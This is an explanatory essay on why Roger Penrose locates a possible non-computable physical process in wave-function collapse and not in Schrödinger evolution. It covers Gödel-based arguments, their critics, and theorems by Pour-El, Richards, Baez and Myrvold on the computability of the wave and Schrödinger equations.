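# Why Penrose looks to wave-function collapse, not the Schrödinger equation, for a non-computable process in physics

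## The two rules of quantum theory, and what it means for a process to be computable

Roger Penrose, an English mathematical physicist, shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes. Since 1989 he has also defended an unusual view of the mind. He argues that mathematicians have an understanding that no computer program could produce, and that because brains are physical objects, some physical process must be beyond what a computer can reproduce. He looks for this process in the collapse of the wave function, the abrupt change that a quantum state undergoes when somebody measures it. He does not expect to find it in the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum systems change from moment to moment.

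### One electron and two rules

An electron has a property called spin. Anyone who measures it along a vertical axis gets one of only two results, "up" or "down". Before the measurement, though, the electron need not be in either condition. Its quantum state, the mathematical object from which physicists calculate everything they can predict about it, may be a weighted sum of the two:

ψ = 0.6 |up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩

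The Greek letter ψ stands for the state (or wave function), and the brackets mark "up" and "down" as states. A weighted sum of states is called a superposition, and its weights, here 0.6 and 0.8, are called coefficients. Under the Born rule, the probability of each result is the square of its coefficient's size. Measuring an electron in this state gives "up" with probability 0.36 and "down" with probability 0.64.

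The state ψ = 0.6 |up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩ describes more than our ignorance of whether the electron is up or down. A second state, 0.6 |up⟩ − 0.8 |down⟩, gives the same odds in a vertical measurement, since squaring removes the minus sign. The two states differ when the spin is measured along a horizontal axis, where the results are "left" and "right". The coefficient for "right" is the sum of the two coefficients divided by √2, so the probability of "right" is 0.98 for ψ and 0.02 for the second state. If 36 per cent of the electrons were simply up and the rest simply down, the result would be "right" half the time. Coefficients may also be complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. In a journal summary of his first book on the subject, Penrose (1990) stresses that there are many different ways of being in two places at once, and that experiments can distinguish them.

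If nobody measures the electron, its state follows the Schrödinger equation:

iħ dψ/dt = Hψ

Here i is the square root of −1, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and H is an operator that represents the energy of the system. Penrose calls this kind of change U, for unitary evolution. "Unitary" means, roughly, that the squared sizes of the coefficients always add up to 1. For instance, an experimenter can use a suitable magnetic pulse to turn any coefficients a and b into 0.6a + 0.8b and −0.8a + 0.6b. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the new coefficients are 1 and 0. A measurement of the electron is then certain to give "up", and the reverse pulse restores the superposition. The whole process is deterministic. U is also linear, meaning that its effect on a sum is the sum of its effects on the parts.

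Measuring the spin vertically instead gives "up" or "down", with probabilities set by the Born rule, and leaves the electron in the state |up⟩ or |down⟩ alone. A second vertical measurement gives the same result. The numbers 0.6 and 0.8 are lost, and no pulse can recover them from that electron. Penrose calls this jump R, for state reduction, which is another name for collapse.

The distinction is much older than Penrose's labels U and R. The mathematician John von Neumann drew it in 1932, in his book *Mathematische Grundlagen der Quantenmechanik*, where he postulated that quantum states change in two different ways. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, matches R to von Neumann's "process I" and U to his "process II".

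Why not treat the measurement as one more case of U? Suppose that a detector has a pointer, which swings left when the electron is up and right when it is down. The detector consists of atoms, so the Schrödinger equation ought to apply to electron and detector together. Start the electron in the state ψ. Because U is linear, the pair ends in the state

0.6 |up, pointer left⟩ + 0.8 |down, pointer right⟩

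The electron and pointer are now entangled, so the pair has a definite state but neither has a state of its own. U never drops a term, so the sum still contains both pointer positions. People who look at a real pointer see only one position, and it takes R to supply it. The philosopher David Albert, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Quantum Theory*, calls the two rules "flatly in contradiction with one another". Physicists call this conflict the measurement problem, and some of their proposed solutions deny that R ever happens. Penrose instead proposes objective reduction (OR), in which collapse is a real physical event that happens whether or not anybody is observing.

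### What a Turing machine can and cannot do

The word "computable" has had an exact meaning since the 1930s, when several logicians defined a step-by-step mechanical procedure. The English mathematician Alan Turing gave the most intuitive definition. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. It has a finite number of internal states and a fixed, finite list of instructions. At each step it reads one symbol. That symbol and the machine's current state determine whether it changes the symbol, which state it enters, and whether it moves one place left or right or halts. Its output is whatever is on the tape when it halts.

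Nobody has found a mechanical procedure on whole numbers that this simple machine cannot carry out. Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, Stephen Kleene and Emil Post proposed definitions that look nothing like Turing's, but all of them pick out exactly the same procedures. The Church–Turing thesis, which Penrose accepts, is the claim that these definitions capture what people mean by a mechanical procedure. One can also number every Turing machine and build a single universal machine that imitates machine n when it finds n on its tape. Penrose calculated that the number of one such universal machine is about 7 × 10¹⁶⁵⁴.

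A function from whole numbers to whole numbers is computable if some Turing machine, given any n, always halts with the function's value for n on its tape. Physics mostly uses real numbers, whose decimals can be endless. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) defined a real number as computable if a machine can write out its decimal expansion. This means the machine can produce the number to any desired accuracy. The numbers π, √2 and 0.6 are computable, but most real numbers are not. Turing pointed out that one can list the computable numbers because one can list the machines, and Georg Cantor had proved in the nineteenth century that no list contains all the real numbers.

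Penrose asks whether Newton's mechanics is computable in the following sense. If the initial data and the constants of nature are computable numbers, and a computable length of time passes, can the resulting state be computed from the initial data? We can ask the same about the electron. In a steady vertical magnetic field, its coefficients at time t are 0.6 and 0.8, each multiplied by a complex number made of a sine and a cosine of the time. A machine can calculate sines and cosines to any number of digits, so U is computable in this simple case.

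There are problems that no machine can solve. One is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could do this in every case. Given a program's number p and an input n, H would always finish, and it would output "halts" if program p stops on n and "loops" if it runs forever. We could then use H to write another program, D. Given a number p, D runs H on program p with p itself as the input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "loops", D stops. D is also a program, so it has a number, d. Suppose D runs on d. If it stops, H must have output "halts", but then D would have gone into its endless loop. If it runs forever, H must have output "loops", but then D would have stopped. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

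Penrose warns that the proof does not identify any particular program whose halting nobody can decide. For any one program, either the algorithm that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct, though we may not know which. Non-computability is a property of an infinite family of questions that no single program can answer in full. Mathematicians have found many such families. Two examples are the questions of whether a set of polynomial equations has a solution in whole numbers and whether a set of polygonal tiles can cover the plane.

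A Π1 sentence (read "pi-one") is a statement that a particular computation never stops. Lagrange's theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares is an example, because it means that a search for an exception would never stop. An oracle is an imagined device that gives a Turing machine answers it could not compute, such as answers to the halting problem. If physics contained a process that worked as an oracle, physics would be non-computable in a very strong sense.

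### Slow, chaotic and unpredictable processes

When people say that computers "cannot do" something, they usually mean that it would take too much time or memory, which is different from being non-computable. For example, describing the joint spin state of 300 electrons takes a separate coefficient for every combination of ups and downs. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer will ever store the full list. But a Turing machine has as much tape and time as it needs, so the evolution of the 300 electrons is still computable. Quantum computers use superposition to finish some of these calculations sooner, but they don't make non-computable problems computable. Penrose says that the machines described by the physicist David Deutsch perform no non-computable operations.

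A chaotic system is highly sensitive to its starting value. One example is the rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Each step doubles any error in the starting value, so after a hundred steps an error in the thirtieth decimal place is large enough to make the answer useless. Someone who has only measured the starting value therefore cannot forecast the hundredth value. The rule is still computable, because a machine given enough digits of the starting value can calculate the hundredth. In 1990 Penrose held that chaotic systems are non-computable only in practice. He was a little more guarded in 2012. He granted that a simulation of a chaotic system will show behaviour the system could have had, but he was not fully convinced that ever finer approximation is good enough when one wants the behaviour that will actually occur, as in a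 weather forecast.

Unpredictability is different from non-computability. Imagine a lamp that is on in the nth minute if program number n halts and off if it does not. The lamp isn't random, and its whole future is settled in advance, but no computer could work out the full pattern. Penrose's summary of his first book ends on this possibility: "Mathematical precision does not imply computability". Such a process would be hard to detect, because a computer could print any finite record of the lamp's flashes. Penrose (1996), replying to critics of his second book, compared this difficulty with that of establishing determinism. No direct experiment can show that the world is deterministic, but we can test a theory in other respects and, if it survives, believe what its mathematics implies, including determinism. He expected to learn that physics is non-computable in the same indirect way.

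The results of R are unpredictable because even a perfect solution of the Schrödinger equation gives only their odds, 0.36 and 0.64 in the example. Those odds are computable. When Penrose calls collapse non-computable, he means that something other than the odds determines which result occurs, and that no machine could reproduce what it determines.

### Penrose's reasoning in outline

Penrose first set out the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a longer version of its logical half in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The physics took its best-known form in a 1996 journal paper on gravity's role in state reduction, and the 2012 foreword summarizes the whole argument in a few pages. Penrose (2026) still treats collapse as a gravitational effect in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, though computability does not come into that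 paper. The argument contains separate claims. A physicist can think quantum theory is incomplete without thinking that collapse is a real event. Others accept that collapse is real but take its results to be pure chance, as the physicists Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber did in a 1986 theory.

1. Some physical process is non-computable. Gödel's theorem of 1931 shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, and Penrose infers that human mathematical understanding does not consist in running an algorithm. He also holds that brains obey the same physical laws as everything else. Those laws must then leave room for something that no computer could imitate.

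2. U is computable. The deterministic equations of classical and quantum physics, Penrose writes, "seem to be of an essentially computable nature". He sets aside the question of how well a computer, which works in separate steps, can follow a continuous change, while granting that it may deserve more study.

3. Present theory has a gap at R. Physicists have other things left to discover, such as what happens at the centre of a black hole, but these look remote from the workings of a brain. The conflict between U and R is, in the words of the foreword, "the only big unknown" in physical law that could matter here. In 1990 Penrose described the place to look as a no-man's-land between the quantum world of atoms and the classical world of cricket balls.

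4. Chance alone does not fill the gap usefully. A brain could not harness a merely random element to achieve something non-computable, in Penrose's view, so the purely probabilistic R of the textbooks has to give way to a non-computable choice. Penrose corrected a misreading on this point in 1996. He had in mind *which* of the superposed alternatives occurs, and not the exact moment at which the superposition ends.

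5. A law involving gravity might fill it. In Einstein's general relativity a mass bends space-time, so a body in a superposition of two places should put space-time itself into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argues that this condition is unstable and gives way to one alternative after a time τ ≈ ħ/E_G. The quantity E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass; for a rigid body it is the energy it would take to pull two coinciding copies apart to that distance against their gravity alone. The formula yields a rough time for the collapse and no rule for its result. That rule he leaves to a theory that nobody has yet written, and Penrose called his own reasons for expecting it to be non-computable "far from conclusive".

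## The argument from Gödel's theorem that some physical process is not computable

Penrose first learned the details of Gödel's theorem in about 1952, in a logic course he attended out of general interest as a graduate student at Cambridge. Until then he had held something close to what people now call strong AI, the view that thinking is computation. He had also worried that some mathematical truths might be forever beyond human reason. In his 1996 reply to critics, he wrote that the lectures persuaded him instead that no fixed set of rules that people trust can cover everything people can work out.

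The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published an argument of this kind in 1961. Penrose gets from there to physics by way of simulation. If computable laws governed everything in a brain, a large enough computer could start from the state of a mathematician's brain, calculate what the brain does next, and print the theorems that the mathematician would go on to prove. The mathematician's powers would then be those of an algorithm. Penrose was still defending the link between consciousness and non-computable physics in 2024, in a conversation that a physics foundation later released, FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*

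### A computation that a trusted procedure cannot certify

The argument needs only Π1 sentences, which state that a particular computation never stops. Mathematicians disagree about whether statements about very large infinite sets are simply true or false, but the argument avoids this dispute because few of them doubt that a given program either stops or does not.

Suppose that mathematicians put every method they trust for establishing Π1 sentences into a single procedure, A, which takes the number q of a program and an input n. If A can show by these methods that program q never stops on n, A halts, and its halting serves as a certificate. Otherwise A may run for ever. A can therefore leave questions unanswered, whereas H, the impossible program for the halting problem, had to answer every one. A only has to be sound, meaning that if it halts on q and n, program q never stops on n.

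1. Give A the same number twice, so that it examines what program n does on input n. The whole task now depends on one number.

2. "Run A on the pair (n, n)" is itself a program with one input, so it has a number in the list of all programs. Call this number k. Program k, given any n, does exactly what A does when it examines program n on input n.

3. Now let n be k. Program k running on input k is the same computation as A examining program k on input k.

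4. Suppose that this computation halts. Then A has certified that program k never stops on input k, although that very computation has just stopped. The certificate is false, which contradicts the soundness of A.

5. So the computation never halts. "Program k never stops on input k" is a true Π1 sentence, and A never certifies it.

Call the sentence G. Anybody who trusts A can follow these steps and has the same grounds for trusting G, so the trusted methods establish a truth that A cannot prove, even though A was meant to contain all those methods. The logician Solomon Feferman, who reviewed *Shadows of the Mind*, did not dispute the theorem itself. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Feferman (1995) summarizes it as showing that if A is sound, it is incomplete.

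Procedure A might be a search through the proofs of a formal system F, a list of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check any proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, G can then be the more familiar statement that F is consistent. This is a Π1 sentence because it states that a search for a contradiction among F's theorems never ends. The mathematician David Hilbert had already noticed that consistency and trust are closely connected. Suppose that F contains ordinary arithmetic and proves, falsely, that no number has some easily checked property. Then some number, say 1,000, does have it. F can confirm this by direct calculation, so F contradicts itself. A consistent F therefore proves only true Π1 sentences. Relying on F for such sentences while doubting its consistency is contradictory.

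A computer could add G to its axioms, but the enlarged system would have an unprovable sentence of its own, and so would the next. Turing showed in 1939 that every true Π1 sentence becomes provable at some stage if this process continues past all the finite stages. As Feferman confirms, however, no algorithm can specify all the steps in advance. Penrose takes this as support for his argument, though it doesn't show that people can always find the next step.

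Gödel's theorem directly implies that mathematicians do not find truths by using what Penrose calls a "knowably sound algorithm". His critics mostly accept this, but they argue that mathematicians could be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

### Goodstein's theorem

Penrose's example of a truth that a familiar set of rules cannot prove is a theorem Reuben Goodstein published in 1944. Take a whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. For example, 4 is 2². Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Now write 26 in powers of 3, as 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, change every 3 to a 4, and again subtract 1. The result is 41, and the next terms are 60, 83 and 109. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the number of steps needed to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's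 theorem is that every such sequence eventually reaches 0.

The proof assigns an ordinal to each number in the sequence by replacing the current base with ω, the first infinite ordinal. Infinite ordinals extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The starting number 2² becomes ω^ω, then 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, and subtracting 1 always makes it smaller. A decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so the original sequence must reach 0.

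In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Yet Penrose points out in the 2012 foreword that people with little training can grasp what the theorem means, and that mathematical understanding readily shows it is true.

The example shows that mathematicians are not confined to Peano arithmetic, but not that they are free of all formal systems, because the proof with ordinals fits easily into standard set theory, whose proofs a computer can check. The same would hold for any other single theorem, since one can always add the principles its proof uses to a list of axioms. Goodstein's theorem is also not a Π1 sentence, since it is a claim that certain computations stop.

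### Errors, complexity and an unknown algorithm

Penrose's foreword lists three ways in which human understanding might be an algorithm despite all this.

One objection is that mathematicians make mistakes. If their reasoning is unsound, a theorem about sound procedures implies nothing about it. Penrose answers that errors can be corrected and that he is concerned with the ideal against which mathematicians correct them. Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, which a critic had cited against Penrose, even provided an ingredient of the correct proof of 1976. Penrose adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would fail too.

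This defence creates a difficulty, because the laws of physics govern actual brains, not ideal mathematicians. Penrose raised the difficulty himself in 1996, when he asked whether real mathematicians might be computational although the ideal they strive for is not. He allowed that this may seem "not unreasonable", but asked how a mere computation could come to recognise and approach such an ideal. The philosopher Hilary Putnam also argued that a program imitating somebody who takes back earlier claims must be able to take back its own, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

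The algorithm might also be so large that nobody could ever write out its sentence G. Penrose thinks size is irrelevant to a question of principle, since we accept Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes even though it deals with primes too large to write down in the observable universe. Penrose is right that G can in principle be constructed from a given algorithm of any length. But length may well be an obstacle to knowing that the algorithm is sound, and unless we know that, we have no reason to believe G.

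That leaves the possibility that we run on an algorithm we do not know. Penrose considers this objection much more relevant than the others and says it was essentially Gödel's own reservation. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. If the mind were a sound machine, that machine's own G would be such a problem. Gödel also left open the possibility that people might discover the machine by observation and still be unable to see that it was sound.

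In the foreword, Penrose replies with an argument from natural selection. The unknown algorithm would have to be extraordinarily sophisticated, with many steps from a system to its G already built in. Our remote ancestors gained nothing from being able to settle questions like Goodstein's, so it would be a mystery how evolution had given them such an algorithm. Penrose thinks evolution instead selected a general capacity for understanding, which helps with almost everything, and that this capacity is not computable.

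But somebody who thinks the mind is a computer can accept nearly all of that. They may say that evolution favoured a general ability to reason, that this ability is a computation, and that higher mathematics is a by-product of it. Penrose has to show that such an ability could not be computable, which is the point at issue. In his 1996 reply, he concedes that the unknown algorithm is not an illogical possibility, though he calls it "a very far-fetched possibility indeed".

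### Whether we can know our own reasoning to be sound

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose tried to close the gap by arguing that if our reasoning is a formal system F, we could tell that F is sound by examining it. Its axioms would look true to us, and it's hard to believe that we rely on rules of inference we would find dubious on inspection.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who reviewed the book for the same symposium as Feferman, thought this one of its least convincing passages. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) objects that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, which will look nothing like axioms and rules. It takes in a statement, runs, and eventually outputs yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into a system with axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program was. Putnam asked readers to imagine the program as a book the size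 of the New York telephone directory, which we could possess without being able to say whether it produces only correct proofs.

Chalmers replies that it wouldn't help Penrose if neuroscientists discovered which algorithm we are, because they would be using evidence from outside the algorithm. Gödel's theorem rules out F proving its own consistency from its own resources, but it doesn't rule out F learning from a brain scan that it is F.

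Penrose replied that he was not asking anyone to read the finished program. He meant the procedures that would produce an intelligent robot, such as neural network training or simulated evolution, which researchers must know to build the robot. He is right about that, but researchers could know how a training process works without knowing that its product reasons soundly, so the gap remains.

Penrose complained that almost all his critics had overlooked a newer argument in the book. This argument does not require anyone to inspect F. Let "I am F" mean that F contains every method of proof that humans can in principle use.

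1. Assume that I am F. I trust my methods of proof, so F is sound.

2. Add the statement "I am F" to F and call the result F′. Given the assumption, F′ is sound as well, since it is a sound system with a true statement added.

3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.

4. But I have just reached that sentence by my own methods from the assumption that I am F. F′ consists of my methods and that assumption, so F′ should have been able to reach it too.

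5. This is a contradiction, and so I am not F, whichever system F may be.

Chalmers found this argument much better than the older ones, but he thought Penrose had rejected the wrong assumption. He supported this with a proof adapted, at Daryl McCullough's suggestion, from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Suppose a reasoner knows basic arithmetic, can draw simple inferences, can tell what it believes, and is certain of its own consistency. Gödel's technique gives a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, it would believe that it believes S and also, because of this equivalence, that it does not, so it would be inconsistent. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe S. That conclusion is equivalent to S, so it now believes S and has contradicted itself.

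The proof does not require the reasoner to be a computer. Chalmers concludes that the contradiction comes from certainty about one's own soundness, and would arise in any mind that had such certainty. Perhaps we are sound, but we cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose answered by restricting what the reasoner may assert. He imagined a reasoner that pronounces only on Π1 sentences and gets every one of them right. Such a reasoner would have to be an oracle, not a computer. It can privately hold that all its pronouncements are true without running into Chalmers's contradiction, because the troublesome sentence about its own beliefs is not a Π1 sentence and it never has to judge it. The restriction does not help a computer program, because "This program never asserts S" means that a search through the program's output never ends, which makes it a Π1 sentence.

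The reply does show that some imaginable reasoners could consistently have complete trust in their own judgements about Π1 sentences, and that no such reasoner is a computer. It doesn't show that human beings are reasoners of this sort. Penrose thinks they obviously are, because the purpose of a proof is to produce belief, and a mathematician who believes what the methods of proof establish must believe the methods sound. Critics answer that people trust those methods as they trust a good instrument, firmly but with no guarantee. The whole disagreement is about whether we know our own reasoning to be sound. Gödel's theorem can't decide this, because it establishes only what follows if we do.

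Feferman shared Penrose's dislike of computational models of the mind, yet he found that the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen the case against them. He pointed out several technical slips, which Penrose accepted, but did not think they damaged the argument by themselves. He also objected that we can trust a system's Gödel sentence, G, without seeing that the whole system is true. It is enough to know that the system is consistent, and logicians often establish this by reducing the system to another that they have better reasons to accept.

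*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges the argument differently, maintaining that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense Hilbert intended, and that the single sentence Gödel proved unprovable is a stronger requirement than Hilbert's. Roughly, the system proves that a certain procedure will show, for any given derivation, that it contains no contradiction. This weakens the popular claim that machines cannot verify their own consistency. It does less damage to Penrose's version, because Gödel's sentence is still a true Π1 sentence that the system cannot prove.

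### Machines that prove theorems

Penrose aimed the argument at machine intelligence. In 1996 he said he expected computers to lack understanding, which he thinks requires awareness. He expected sensitive enough questioning to expose a computer without understanding in most cases, and he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" that he had written for a fictional one. Computers now do this routinely, and they also prove open conjectures. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers, which he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean, and Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*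 that the Lean community certified it the next day. In October OpenAI had released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis is even equivalent to a Π1 sentence, the kind of truth Penrose's argument is about. These results count heavily against his forecasts of what machines can achieve, but they don't affect the logical step in his argument. Lean checks proofs by fixed rules, and if the rules are consistent, there is a true Π1 sentence that no Lean proof can establish, however capable the AI that writes it. No list of theorems can show whether people can go beyond every such set of rules. Penrose's defenders may say that the machines still do not understand what they prove. The Princeton mathematician Peter Sarnak makes a similar distinction in Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), where he calls the hypothesis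 "verified" and reserves the word "theorem" for what people can understand and explain. But Gödel's theorem is about which truths a procedure can prove, whether or not it understands them, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classes the Gödelian argument as a claim about the inputs and outputs that computers can manage.

### What physics loses if the argument fails

The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that we could learn anything about physics from such an argument. Everything a person says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program could print it all. Penrose replied that by this reasoning we could not learn any physical theory from observation, since astronomers' records of the planets are finite too. He added that a table of answers to every possible question would have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated, and that whoever filled it with correct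 answers would need the understanding it was supposed to replace. These replies are reasonable, but they also show that the case for non-computable physics depends on what mathematicians could do in principle, since no record of what they have done could establish it.

If the argument succeeded, it would prove more than Penrose needs. The five steps that defeat procedure A also defeat a Turing machine with an oracle for the halting problem, and machines with stronger oracles. Penrose accepts this, and has proposed a "cautious oracle", which may decline to answer, as a closer model of the mathematical mind, but the same reasoning defeats that too. So the argument would also count against many of the non-computable laws that might have replaced the computable ones. Penrose admits that it is hard to imagine how a physical theory could incorporate a capacity of this kind.

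If the Gödel argument fails, Chalmers writes, readers have little reason left to accept that physics is non-computable. Penrose does not entirely agree, because he has motives for changing quantum theory, such as the conflict between U and R, that have nothing to do with minds. Quantum theory may therefore still be incomplete, and collapse may still be a real event. But the further claim that no computer could reproduce the outcome of a collapse would lose its main support, and his remaining reasons for it come from speculation about quantum gravity. The failure would not show that physics is computable, either, because that depends on the equations, which mathematicians can study without any theory of the mind.

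## Theorems on whether the Schrödinger equation can be computed

Penrose's second premise is that U is computable. This is plainly true for a single spin in a steady magnetic field, but most systems are harder. The wave function of an electron in a molecule spreads over all of space, and its Schrödinger equation is a partial differential equation, which relates how fast the state changes in time to how it varies from place to place. A partial differential equation can be simple and determine the future exactly, yet turn a computable starting condition into a non-computable future. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, of the University of Minnesota, proved that this happens with one of the oldest equations in physics.

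### A wave with a non-computable future

The equation describes waves such as sound. Let u be the amount by which the air pressure at a point differs from its average, and measure distance in units that make the speed of the waves 1. Then

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²

The values of u at time 0, together with their rates of change, determine u at every later time.

The function u depends on real numbers, and the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk gave the standard definition of "computable" for such functions in the 1950s. A program computes a function F if, for any number x, it can produce F(x) to any desired accuracy after reading finitely many digits of x. A function that jumps is not computable in this sense, because finitely many digits of x may not be enough to determine which side of the jump x is on.

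If a wave on a line starts at rest with the shape f(x), half of it travels each way. Earman (1986), in *Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability*, gives the formula u(x, t) = ½[f(x + t) + f(x − t)], so a program that computes f can also be used to compute u.

In three dimensions a wave can converge on a point. Suppose that it starts at rest and has the same shape f(r) in every direction, where r is the distance from the centre. The product r·u then obeys the equation for waves on a line, and it follows that the pressure at the centre is

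u(0, t) = f(t) + t f′(t)

Here f′ is the derivative, or slope, of f. The focused wave therefore depends on the slope of the starting wave, and a computable function can have a non-computable slope. John Myhill published an example in 1971, and Boche and Pohl (2022) cite the fact that the slope can be non-computable even at a computable point.

One such function is easy to write down. Let a machine run all programs in turn, doing a few steps of each, and let a(0), a(1), a(2) and so on be the numbers of the programs that halt, in the order in which the machine finds them. Define

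f(r) = Σ 2^(−a(k)) · 2^(−k) sin(2^k (r − 1))

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each term is a ripple, and later ripples are finer and lower. The function f is computable, because the terms after the kth add up to less than 2^(−k), so a machine can stop once the remainder is negligible. The slope at r = 1 is another matter. Each ripple 2^(−k) sin(2^k (r − 1)) has slope 1 there, however low it is, so

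f′(1) = Σ 2^(−a(k)) = α

No machine can calculate α to any desired accuracy. If one could, we could decide whether program n halts by running all programs until those that have halted contribute a total within 2^(−n) of α. If program n halted after that, it would add another 2^(−n) and push the total above α. So program n halts only if it has already done so, and checking this would solve the halting problem, which no machine can do.

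Since f(1) = 0, a wave that starts with this shape has pressure α at the centre at time 1. (Strictly, one should multiply f by a smooth function that is 1 near r = 1 and 0 near the centre and far away, which leaves the slope at r = 1 unchanged.) So a computable starting wave that follows a simple, deterministic equation can have a non-computable pressure at a computable place and time.

The computer scientist Klaus Weihrauch considered whether an engineer could use such a wave to build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. In *non-computable waves* (2000), a contribution to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he tries three ways of doing it. Setting up f exactly is impossible, because it would require controlling infinitely many features of the wave. The engineer might instead make a series of increasingly accurate copies. Copies that match only the height of f are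 useless, because a ripple too low to notice can have a steep slope, which focusing turns into pressure. Copies that also match the slope would give results that converge on the right value, but making them would require knowing the slope, which is the non-computable quantity the machine was supposed to find.

By then Weihrauch and the mathematician Ning Zhong had proved, in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (1999), that a machine can calculate the later wave if its input describes the slopes of the starting wave as well as its height. Earman likewise reports that the difficulty disappears if one measures the difference between two waves by its energy, which depends on slopes, instead of by its greatest height.

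### Why U passes the test that the wave equation fails

Pour-El and Richards then worked out which processes preserve computability in general, and presented the answer in *The First Main Theorem and Its Applications*, a chapter of their 1989 book. The theorem concerns linear operators, such as U, that turn one function or state into another. Each function or state has a length, or norm. For a wave this may be its greatest height; for a quantum state it is the square root of the sum of the squared sizes of the coefficients. An operator is bounded if, for some fixed number K, the output is never more than K times as long as the input.

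Roughly, bounded operators preserve computability and unbounded ones do not. The exact theorem requires the operator T to be closed, which means that if a sequence of inputs converges to x and the outputs converge to y, then T turns x into y. The usual operators of physics are closed. T must also "act effectively" on a generating set. This means that there is a computable list of basic states whose combinations come arbitrarily close to every state, and a single program can calculate what T does to each state on the list. If both conditions hold, T turns every computable state it can act on into a computable state if and only if it is bounded.

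The focusing of waves is unbounded when length means greatest height. The ripple 2^(−k) sin(2^k (r − 1)) is only 2^(−k) high, but after one unit of time it produces a pressure of 1 at the centre. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no K is big enough. The spreading of heat is bounded, because the hottest point never gets hotter. The survey *The Structure of Computability in Analysis and Physical Theory* uses this difference to explain why a computable distribution of heat always stays computable, while a computable wave may not.

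U is unitary, so it preserves the length of every state and is therefore bounded, with K = 1. To calculate the later state to within a given small error, a machine finds a finite combination of basic states within half that error of the starting state, then calculates what U does to the combination with an error of less than the other half. U cannot widen the gap between the starting state and the combination, so the total error stays within the limit.

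The energy operator H in the Schrödinger equation is usually unbounded, because it contains derivatives. The philosopher Jeffrey Ketland (2000) pointed out that this does not matter, because the equation's solution depends on H only through the time-evolution operator U. He tentatively concluded that computable states always have computable futures. Myrvold had already given a careful version of this result in *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, showing that a machine can calculate U for any length of time if one program can calculate what H does to the basic states and H meets a technical condition.

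Myrvold also looked for non-computable predictions elsewhere in the theory. Applying H to a computable state ψ can give a non-computable result, but nobody measures Hψ. The state's average energy, which can be measured, is computable. He did find a computable measurable quantity and a computable state for which the probability of a result strictly between 0 and 1 is a non-computable number. But the probability of getting exactly 0 is not zero, and including 0 in the range makes the total probability exactly 1. The non-computable number therefore matters only if an instrument can tell a result of 0 from every result just above it, and no instrument can. Myrvold found no testable prediction of quantum mechanics that is non-computable when the data are computable.

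### Atoms and molecules

These results apply to an actual system only if its H meets the conditions. In *Recursivity in Quantum Mechanics*, Baez (1983) proved that this is true of the most important systems, those with any number of particles that attract or repel each other by electrical (Coulomb) forces, as electrons and atomic nuclei do. He showed that a machine can calculate the later state of such a system from its starting state, the masses, the charges, Planck's constant and the time.

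The main obstacle is that H is unbounded, which makes it awkward to approximate. Baez worked instead with the operator (H + i)⁻¹, which never lengthens a state, and used it to build approximations to U. He then had to show that a machine can measure their error. Because U preserves length, he could choose the approximations so that the error at time t is exactly as large as the error the same method makes at time 0. The right answer at time 0 is the starting state, so a machine can measure the error there and refine the approximation until the error is small enough.

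Baez also explained why the non-computability of the wave equation does not carry over to the Schrödinger equation. In the theory of sound, the pressure at a single point has a meaning, but the value of a quantum wave function at a single point does not matter, because every measurable average depends on the state as a whole, and two functions that differ only at isolated points represent the same state. Zhong and Weihrauch later obtained similar results for a particle subject to an external force. The length of a wave function is usually measured by adding up squares, but one can add up pth powers instead, for other numbers p. According to nLab's *computable physics*, Zhong and Weihrauch found that U is computable only for p = 2, the case that corresponds to the Born rule.

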